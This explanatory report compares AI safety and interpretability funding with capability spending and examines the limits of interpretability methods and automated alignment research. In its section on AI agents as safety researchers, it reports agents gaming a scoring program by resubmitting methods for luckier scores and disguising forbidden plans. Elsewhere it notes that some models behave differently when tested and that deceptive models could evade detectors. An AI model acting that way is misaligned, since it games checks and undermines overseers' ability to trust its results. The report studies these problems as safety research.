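Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a category broader than technical safety research and far broader than interpretability.

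Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and the rest to serving users. The proposed third of that $5 billion would be nearly $1.7 billion, ten times what Coefficient Giving committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). These figures don't show how far OpenAI fell short of the proposal, because the $5 billion includes whatever computing its own safety researchers used, which companies rarely report separately.

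The fraction expresses a priority, not an estimate of what the research would cost. But it has a clear denominator, which many later comparisons lack.

### What funders report for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

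Some of this money is for security and fieldbuilding rather than technical research, and the grantmaker doesn't report a separate figure for interpretability. In an earlier call for proposals, in 2025, it offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki. An even split would have given each area about $1.9 million.

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has far more money than it had in 2024. Its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March 2026. That month its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That money has to cover life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as safety.

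The part most relevant to safety is the AI resilience programme, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for it. The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's impact on young people, but he doesn't say how much each area will get. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". There is little reason to assume that most of the $130 million will go to technical research.

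The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, has a narrower purpose. It had over £27 million in February 2026 and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Split equally, £27 million would give each project £450,000. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* says grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and lists fields from economics to cryptography.

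Among the smaller funders, Schmidt Sciences launched a $10 million programme of basic research on AI safety and made 27 grants in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million that year, roughly $29 million of it to AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. Its running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, Longview will direct about $350 million that year.

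The startup Goodfire is the only organization covered here that works on interpretability alone. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In early 2026 it announced a $150 million round that valued it at $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Some of that $150 million will do little for safety, because investors expect a return and the company also sells tools to improve models and searches biological models for medical discoveries.

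In the table, "committed" money is money that funders have promised or investors have put in, though recipients may take years to spend it.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Period | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | committed | technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | 2026 | projected | technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
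| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | 2025 | spent | all AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $350 million | 2026 | projected | all AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $29 million | 2025 | committed | all AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2025 | committed | technical safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | over $130 million | 2026 | projected | all AI safety, plus biosecurity and cybersecurity |
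| Alignment Project | over £27 million | 2026 | committed | technical safety |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | several years from 2024 | committed | technical safety |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | five years from 2024 | committed | all AI safety |
| Goodfire | $50 million | 2025 | committed | interpretability, including commercial work |
| Goodfire | $150 million | 2026 | committed | interpretability, including commercial work |

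Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because funders give to one another's programmes and support the same groups. Adding recipients' announcements would repeat more of it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and much of that $30 million is already in the funders' own totals. Even allowing for overlaps, donors and governments will probably commit between one and two billion dollars to all AI safety in 2026. Interpretability's share is certainly much smaller, but nobody can calculate it from these announcements.

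### Two ratios and why they disagree

Spending on capability is far larger and just as hard to define. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. AI companies without enough data centres of their own rent computing power. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade could be worth up to $807 billion, although some are conditional.

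Under one of these agreements, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Coefficient Giving's projected $1 billion for all of 2026 would cover about ten days of those payments.

The first ratio compares the grantmaker's 2025 commitments with the four companies' capital spending in the same year:

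$351 million ÷ $400 billion ≈ 0.09 per cent, or about 1 to 1,140

The second compares half of its projected total for 2026 with Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of the year:

$500 million ÷ $8.95 billion ≈ 5.6 per cent, or about 1 to 18

The two results differ by a factor of more than 60, although both count safety money from the same funder. A little of the difference arises because they cover different years and the funder's giving is growing. Most of it arises because one result compares the grants with the investments of four giant companies, and the other compares them with the costs of a single, smaller company.

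The choice of numerator affects the ratio just as much. Dividing Goodfire's $50 million round by the four companies' capital spending gives a ratio of 1 to 8,000. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, has often repeated an estimate of 2,000 to 1, which he attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His figure is well within the range that these choices can produce. Such a ratio means little unless the person quoting it says which amounts are being compared.

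Both denominators are larger than the actual spending on capability research. Companies can also use the data centres that train models to answer customers' questions, store files and rank advertisements. Anthropic's bill includes the cost of running Claude for paying users, and the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the same six months. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about two sevenths of its computing costs in 2024 on serving users. If the same share applied to Anthropic in 2026, the second ratio would become about 1 to 13. The true share could be very different, since Anthropic's sales have grown enormously.

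The safety side of both ratios leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Anthropic's interpretability team is excluded, for example, but its computing costs are part of the $8.95 billion on the other side. Moving such costs across would increase the safety total, but companies seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to do this. Outsiders would also have to decide how to classify research that serves both safety and capability. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and became one of the main ways to make chatbots useful.

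Some costs of safety don't appear in research budgets. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay could have cost more than many of the grants in the table, but none of that money would have gone to interpretability research.

### People and papers

Counts of people have the same weaknesses. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, estimated that the world had about 300 technical alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 researchers working on machine learning capabilities. He based the larger number partly on attendance of about 30,000 at a single conference. Many machine learning researchers work on subjects far from large language models, such as medical imaging, so the comparison exaggerates how many people work on the capabilities of models like Claude.

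In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, compared with about 300 and 100 in 2022. He listed AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of each, so the totals depend on which organisations he included. They also miss many academics who study relevant problems without calling their work AI safety. Only some of the 600 work on interpretability.

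If these figures are roughly right, money has grown much faster than staff. The number of technical researchers doubled in three years, while Coefficient Giving's annual commitments are set to grow about sixfold in two. Some of the extra money pays for computing and higher salaries, because the grantmaker wants its grantees to compete for talent. Some groups are also growing quickly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

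A shortage of grantmakers also limits funding. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same case. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and $1 billion to commit, or roughly $14 million per person. To keep up, it has reduced the number of approvals needed and shortened its investigations. It approved one initial grant of $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

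Publication data cover a longer period. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, put the share at about 2 per cent for 2017 to 2022, or around 30,000 articles. It used a classifier to identify relevant papers by their titles and abstracts. The result depends heavily on how broad the classifier's definition of "safety" is, since a paper on making image recognition more reliable might count under one definition but not another. Interpretability's share must be smaller, because the figure covers all research relevant to safety.

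A paper count also gives a student's short experiment the same weight as a project that used thousands of chips, and it leaves out unpublished work. If companies keep more of their capability research secret than of their safety research, which seems likely for commercial reasons, then safety's share of publications is larger than its share of all research.

### Whether the sums are already large

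Critics of the AI safety movement see the same money as evidence of a well-funded lobby. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to Fortune (2025), she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

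A later count by Weiss-Blatt came to nearly $3 billion, but it mixes past spending with projections, which can make up much of such a total. Coefficient Giving's own totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 add up to just over $1.5 billion, about two thirds of which is the projection for 2026. Grantees will take years to spend some of that money. Weiss-Blatt's count covers all AI safety, including campaigns for regulation, so it provides very little evidence about interpretability funding. Still, it is evidence against the view that AI safety has almost no money, which was more accurate ten years ago.

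The Bull Moose Project, an American political group, gives an even larger figure. It claims that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged a further $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's article about the claim "deceptive". Most of the headline figure probably has nothing to do with AI. The Post's own summary mentions $611 million for political candidates, undisclosed political groups and AI safety organisations, only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and AI safety made up only about 12 per cent of its giving in the older analysis.

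### What a ratio can't show

Another objection is that the ratio of safety to capability spending doesn't show how much money safety research needs. If explaining a model well enough to release it safely would cost $500 million, $1 billion is plenty, even when capability spending is a thousand times larger. If it would cost $50 billion, spending one dollar in three on safety might still be too little. The ratio would also double if companies halved their spending on data centres, even if researchers learned nothing new about a model.

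This objection is right about the one-third proposal, which would need an estimate of costs to justify that particular fraction. But it assumes that the cost of safety research doesn't depend on spending on capability, and for interpretability that is doubtful. Larger models have more to explain. By Olah's rough estimate, a full feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet could already have taken up to 10,000 times the compute of the existing one. If the work grows with the models, a budget that stays the same buys a smaller share of an explanation every year. (Whether a larger budget would buy much more is a separate matter.)

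Capability spending also raises the price of safety research, because both need the same chips and the same people. An interpretability researcher who can write efficient code for thousands of chips is valuable to any AI company. Outside groups have to pay more to hire them, so doubling a grant may not pay for twice as many researchers. This is probably the best reason to keep tracking the ratio between the two kinds of spending.

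Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. One per cent of the cash on hand would be $1.3 billion, more than the projected 2026 total for the field's largest outside funder. Anthropic has committed most of its future money to computing, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion in agreements. Even so, a shortage of cash would not justify leaving out an interpretability experiment that cost a few million dollars.

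Much of the outside money now depends on the success of the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged large parts of their fortunes to charity, although the pledges aren't legally binding. TNW, a technology news site, notes that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on a handful of AI companies, and asks what the field will do when "the money and the risk stop rising together". If AI shares fell sharply, grants could shrink while the models already in use remained just as hard to explain.

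## Whether extra resources turn into understanding as readily as into capability

More money would let interpretability groups hire more people and rent more chips. Developers know fairly well how to use people and chips to make a model more capable, but researchers have no equally reliable way to use them to understand one. A larger budget would address only some of the reasons for this.

### One error to reduce

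Training a language model mostly means reducing a single number, the loss, which falls in a regular way as developers add computing power. They describe the relation with a scaling law:

L = E + kC^(−a)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. Developers estimate *E*, *k* and *a* from smaller training runs. Suppose *E* is 1.7, *a* is 0.15 and the current model has a loss of 2.2, so the removable part is 0.5. Ten times the computing power multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, lowering the loss to 2.05. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.95. The second step costs ten times as much as the first and lowers the loss by less, but a company can forecast both results before spending the money.

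The law doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain, so developers also run benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how capability researchers train a model, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. They learn fairly quickly whether each change helped.

Feature dictionaries also follow a scaling law, so a laboratory can lower their error by adding resources, but it can't tell how much understanding it gains by doing so.

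### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

Broadly, an explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really does, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. For a circuit, researchers can measure how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works, and how much disappears when they disable it. Barez and colleagues define the two scores as:

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

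necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 81 per cent with only the circuit working, and 63 per cent with the circuit disabled. The circuit's sufficiency is 0.9, but its necessity is only 0.3. The circuit can do the task, but the model can mostly do it some other way. A researcher who tested only sufficiency could easily mistake the circuit for the whole explanation.

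Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently, so two papers can both report a faithful circuit and mean different things. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use the term for roughly what Barez and colleagues call sufficiency. Barez and colleagues use it for whether the importance a method assigns to each part matches that part's measured effect.

Geng and colleagues also found that the usual faithfulness score can be higher for the worse circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, found by four automated methods on four language tasks, and checked whether the circuit with the higher score also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts. It did worse in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

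The likely cause is the test. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive inputs they would not normally get, and a circuit can score well because it happens to suit those inputs. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of the 100 wrong preferences the researchers selected for this check.

The score's accuracy also depends on the kind of replacement signal. Geng and colleagues made many variants of a published circuit for the task of giving a year later than the one in the prompt. When they compared the circuits in pairs, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4 per cent of pairs if the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent if they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse at the task.

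The score and the behavioural test should disagree somewhat, because the score compares whole probability distributions while the test checks only answers. The test is also an imperfect standard, because it replaces signals outside the circuit. But a difference of 25 points is too large to dismiss as a near tie. The disagreement is a particular problem for automated searches, because more computing power helps them find circuits with higher scores, whether or not those circuits are better explanations.

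### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a method on networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr compiles a known program into a transformer, and InterpBench provides partly artificial models with known computations. Other benchmarks use ordinary language models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has standard tasks for finding circuits and the variables they use, and RAVEL tests whether a method can locate the features for a given concept. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) says such test environments make recovery and faithfulness easier to check.

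*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes requiring a method to recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before researchers apply it to an opaque model. It also proposes that they randomise the labels or the weights and reject any explanation that still holds afterwards. *MechRL* (2026), which describes agents trained to find circuits, warns that a circuit can score highly on faithfulness and still be an artefact. Its checks include replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size, which should perform badly if the particular connections matter.

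*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of current interpretability methods by ordinary scientific standards: whether their claims can be proved false, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything. None meets all three. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

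Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. If people are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation's value is 0.1. This measure is close to what most people mean by understanding, but studies with human participants are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help anyone else.

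Money would help a good deal, since it could pay for more benchmarks, repeated experiments and human studies. But a method that recovers a known program from a small network may still fail on a large model like Claude, and money can't provide a correct explanation of that model to check the method's results against.

### Models that change before anyone explains them

Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about two months in 2026. A circuit found in one model may not exist in the next, so interpretability researchers may have to check all their findings again for each new model. Developers can reuse their code, data and benchmarks when they train a successor.

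How much work it takes to rebuild an interpretability tool for a new model depends on the method. A J-lens takes little computing power to rebuild, but a transcoder takes far more, and someone then has to label its features. More money would speed this up, and would help more if different models developed the same features and circuits. In the modular addition experiments, however, even a change in training settings could produce a different circuit.

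*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that the size, complexity and opacity of models are growing exponentially and outpacing researchers' ability to understand them. This is a judgement, since the paper doesn't measure opacity. It also reports that researchers who already studied language models accused newcomers from mechanistic interpretability of rediscovering existing methods, and that much of the newcomers' work appeared on blogs and forums that research databases don't cover. Extra funding could produce more duplication if the groups don't read one another's work.

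### Explaining a run of actions

Circuit methods that explain one token at a time are poorly suited to AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions, each changing what the agent has to respond to next. Researchers could trace every token, but *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing takes a lot of computation even for a long chain of thought.

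In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied agents that try to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Over 300 runs, 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

A linear probe could predict these invented actions before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 where guessing gives 0.5. Steering the model along a direction taken from a probe corrected, at best, 85 per cent of invented actions while spoiling 7 per cent of valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the number of invented ones would fall from about 675 to about 200, including the newly spoiled ones.

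This would be a valuable improvement, but it doesn't explain why the model invents actions. The steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the format of the action list. The direction therefore seems to represent the format as well as the fault, so a developer who relied on it could lose its protection after a minor redesign.

Attempts to find the parts of the model responsible for the fault were less successful. The best combination of attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9 per cent of invented actions. Amplifying a single layer could turn a valid action into a faulty one, but the result was often gibberish rather than the kind of plausible search box the agent normally invented. A pretrained sparse autoencoder gave no clearly interpretable features for the fault.

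Circuit methods usually compare two runs that differ in one controlled way, as Wang and colleagues did by changing the names in a sentence. Aghzal and colleagues tried removing an agent's chosen valid action from its list. This led to an invented action only 38 per cent of the time, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. The source of the agent's information also varied, because in half of the valid steps it had used the same item earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

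The study covers one fault in one small model, so it doesn't show how hard other agents would be to explain. More money could pay for dictionaries trained on agents' activity. It could also pay for benchmarks for interpretability on agents, which Aghzal and colleagues say don't yet exist. But they also had no good way to compare runs on changing websites, and researchers need a new method as well as a larger budget to solve that problem.

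### Access to models and reasons to study them

Outside researchers can buy chips with a larger grant, but not access to the weights of leading models such as Claude. Companies could let these researchers run experiments on company computers without handing over the weights, at little cost compared with training a model.

Access alone might not make the results credible. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that independent safety groups face distrust because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and because AI researchers share a pool of investors and funders. More money from the same sources could deepen this distrust.

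Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to improve models than to explain them. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion to be spent on scaling AI over five years. A more capable model can attract customers as soon as it is released, while a better explanation of an existing model might attract some but might also reveal a reason to delay the next release.

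The incentives don't all favour speed. Mills notes that supporters of rapid development point to civil or criminal liability for unsafe products, and Amodei expects some customers to pay for models whose decisions they can explain. Mills's article relies mainly on the opinions of insiders and critics, so it can't show how much commercial pressure reduces interpretability research. But that pressure does explain why a company with plenty of cash might still underfund the work.

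### When two growth rates differ

Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months and understanding every 12. These rates are invented, and nobody has a unit in which understanding could double, but the example shows what follows when one thing grows faster than another. If both start at 1, then after *t* months:

capability ÷ understanding = 2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/12) = 2^(t/6)

After a year, capability has grown eightfold and understanding twofold, so their ratio has grown fourfold. After two years it has grown sixteenfold.

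Suppose a breakthrough multiplies understanding by ten overnight but leaves its growth rate unchanged. The ratio of capability to understanding returns to its old value when 2^(t/6) = 10, which takes about 20 months. If the breakthrough instead halved the doubling time of understanding to 6 months, the ratio would double each year, and it would take about 40 months to offset a further tenfold gain. A lasting change in the growth rate is therefore worth more in the long run than a single large gain.

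Understanding might also compound, with each discovery making the next one easier. Cammarata expects this of neuron labels, which he compares to entries in a crossword. If understanding takes 12 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, the fifth takes less than 4 months. The ratio of capability to understanding would grow for almost three years, peak at about 18 times its starting value, and then fall. Nobody has shown that interpretability compounds like this, but it might, so a widening gap now doesn't prove that the gap will widen forever.

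For some purposes the ratio may not matter. If a developer needs eight times today's understanding to build a reliable detector for one kind of fault, and understanding doubles every 12 months, reaching that level takes three years however capable models have become. This works only if the required level stays fixed. If more capable models hide the fault better, so that the required level doubles every 8 months, understanding never catches up. The required level is probably closer to fixed for detecting harmful requests than for detecting deception by a model that is trying to evade the detector.

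### AI agents as safety researchers

Developers already use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) considers whether models could also speed up alignment research. A larger study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, mostly in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

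Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

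share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100 closes 45/60, or 75 per cent, of the gap. The program combined these shares across benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

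For each of the ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

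That comparison favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on the alignment audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. This is encouraging for using one generation of models to align the next, although the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

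Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some had disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's term "well-characterized" fits the evidence better, because the agents' work depended on people already knowing how to measure the faults.

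Interpretability has few measures of that quality. An agent told to maximise a circuit's faithfulness could find the kind of misleading circuit that Geng and colleagues describe. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that agents trained to satisfy human judges will tend to make the mistakes those judges are least likely to notice. The agents may also share weaknesses because they come from the same model.

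Suppose a safety case uses five tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five mislead is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same assumption, it could be as high as 10 per cent. Running more agents makes a shared error harder to notice, because they produce more evidence that appears to agree.

Direct tests of interpretability agents have had mixed results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks with sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to experts at separating a target concept from similar ones, but were far behind them at using features to steer a model. They also often misread their own measurements. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose circuit analyses seemed competitive with earlier ones, but finds flaws in scoring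 agents by whether they replicate published results. Those results may be incomplete, as the published indirect object circuit was.

Agents could still take over much of the labelling and routine testing, and their limits may not last. But AI labour speeds up capability research too. If it doubled both growth rates in the example above, capability would double every 2 months and understanding every 6, and the ratio of capability to understanding would grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. To stop the ratio growing, AI labour would have to help interpretability much more than capability. Chen and colleagues fear it will help capability more, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

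### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Even if safety research can use more computing power well, a company has to take it from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. In the model, the company's total computing power doubles every six months, and its AI surpasses the best human experts after 18 months.

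Gan assumes that both kinds of research have diminishing returns:

pace of capability research ∝ √(computing power for capability)

pace of safety learning ∝ ½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5%)

Quadrupling the computing power for capability research therefore doubles its pace, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes. Quadrupling safety's share of computing power raises the pace of safety learning by only half, because Gan assumes that half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power. For example, a company can learn some things just by watching its models in use.

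In the model, safety knowledge steadily reduces the risk of people losing control of AI. At the original 5 per cent share, it halves the later risk about every eight months. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 per cent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25 per cent. Both figures are judgements, and he presents his results as what follows from them, not as forecasts.

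Taking computing power for safety research from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but exposes people to each level of capability for longer and delays the finished system. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. If customers would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the computing power once development finished, they would lose a lot of service to a delay, so they lose less overall if the safety share comes from their current services. Below that threshold, they lose less if it comes from capability research.

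If lost services are limited to about two months' worth, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder case. The plan devotes more computing power to safety early on, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk. Taking computing power from capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

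But that conclusion depends on the starting shares. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. If that spending counts as capability research, capability research becomes the cheaper source regardless of what customers would receive later. Some of the spending is for safety, though apparently not much. Gan cites an Anthropic figure of about 6 per cent of research computing for safety in one week of 2026.

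The model can help a company decide where to find computing power for safety, but it assumes that using more computing power for safety research lowers risk. Gan chose the rate of learning to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, without drawing on any interpretability results. If more of the learning came from time and experience than he assumes, extra computing power for safety would reduce risk less, and slowing capability research would become more attractive.

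## Whether basic research can close the gap

Money and computing power alone can't supply a method that nobody has invented. Some researchers therefore hope basic science will change what interpretability can do. They point to steam engines, which engineers built long before anyone could explain them. Hyperdimensional makes this comparison and adds that trying to understand the engines eventually led to thermodynamics, the science of heat and work.

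The best argument for basic science is that it lets engineers try things they would not otherwise think of. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares AI developers who see no need for theory to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work heat can do 112 years later, in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the theory its lasting form in 1850 and 1851, almost 140 years after the engine.

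In the meantime, engineers improved steam engines enough that by 1840 the machines were driving mills, trains and Atlantic ships. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by changing one dimension at a time and measuring the result, much as AI developers adjust a training run and check the benchmarks. James Watt's work was closer to interpretability. He had no general theory of heat engines, but he measured how much steam a model engine used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water cooled on every stroke. He then added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot.

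Thermodynamics then told engineers how much better an engine could get:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26 per cent. Most engines of the time turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, so they could be made much more efficient, and the formula showed that hotter steam would raise the limit. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

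The comparison offers less support for using theory to improve safety. Exploding boilers killed many people on American steamboats, and in 1852 Congress responded with a law that required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Inspectors filled a boiler with water at more than its working pressure and checked whether it held, which required no knowledge of thermodynamics. But some AI models, unlike boilers, behave differently when they are being tested.

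AI researchers can't wait a century, but they may not have to, because neural networks are easier to study than many natural systems. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that biologists have to rely on imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can record any part of a network and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows. A greater difficulty is that a general theory of neural networks might help people design better ones without enabling a developer to determine whether a particular new model is deceptive. Thermodynamics, for example, describes heat engines in general but can't identify which rivet will fail in a given boiler.

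### Useful tasks or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from reverse-engineering models. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. More capable models had also made it possible to study new safety questions directly.

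A team that follows this approach picks a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task that shows whether the work is helping now. Proxy tasks include finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model and preventing a model from becoming misaligned without changing its training data. Google DeepMind recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when those fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the result. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

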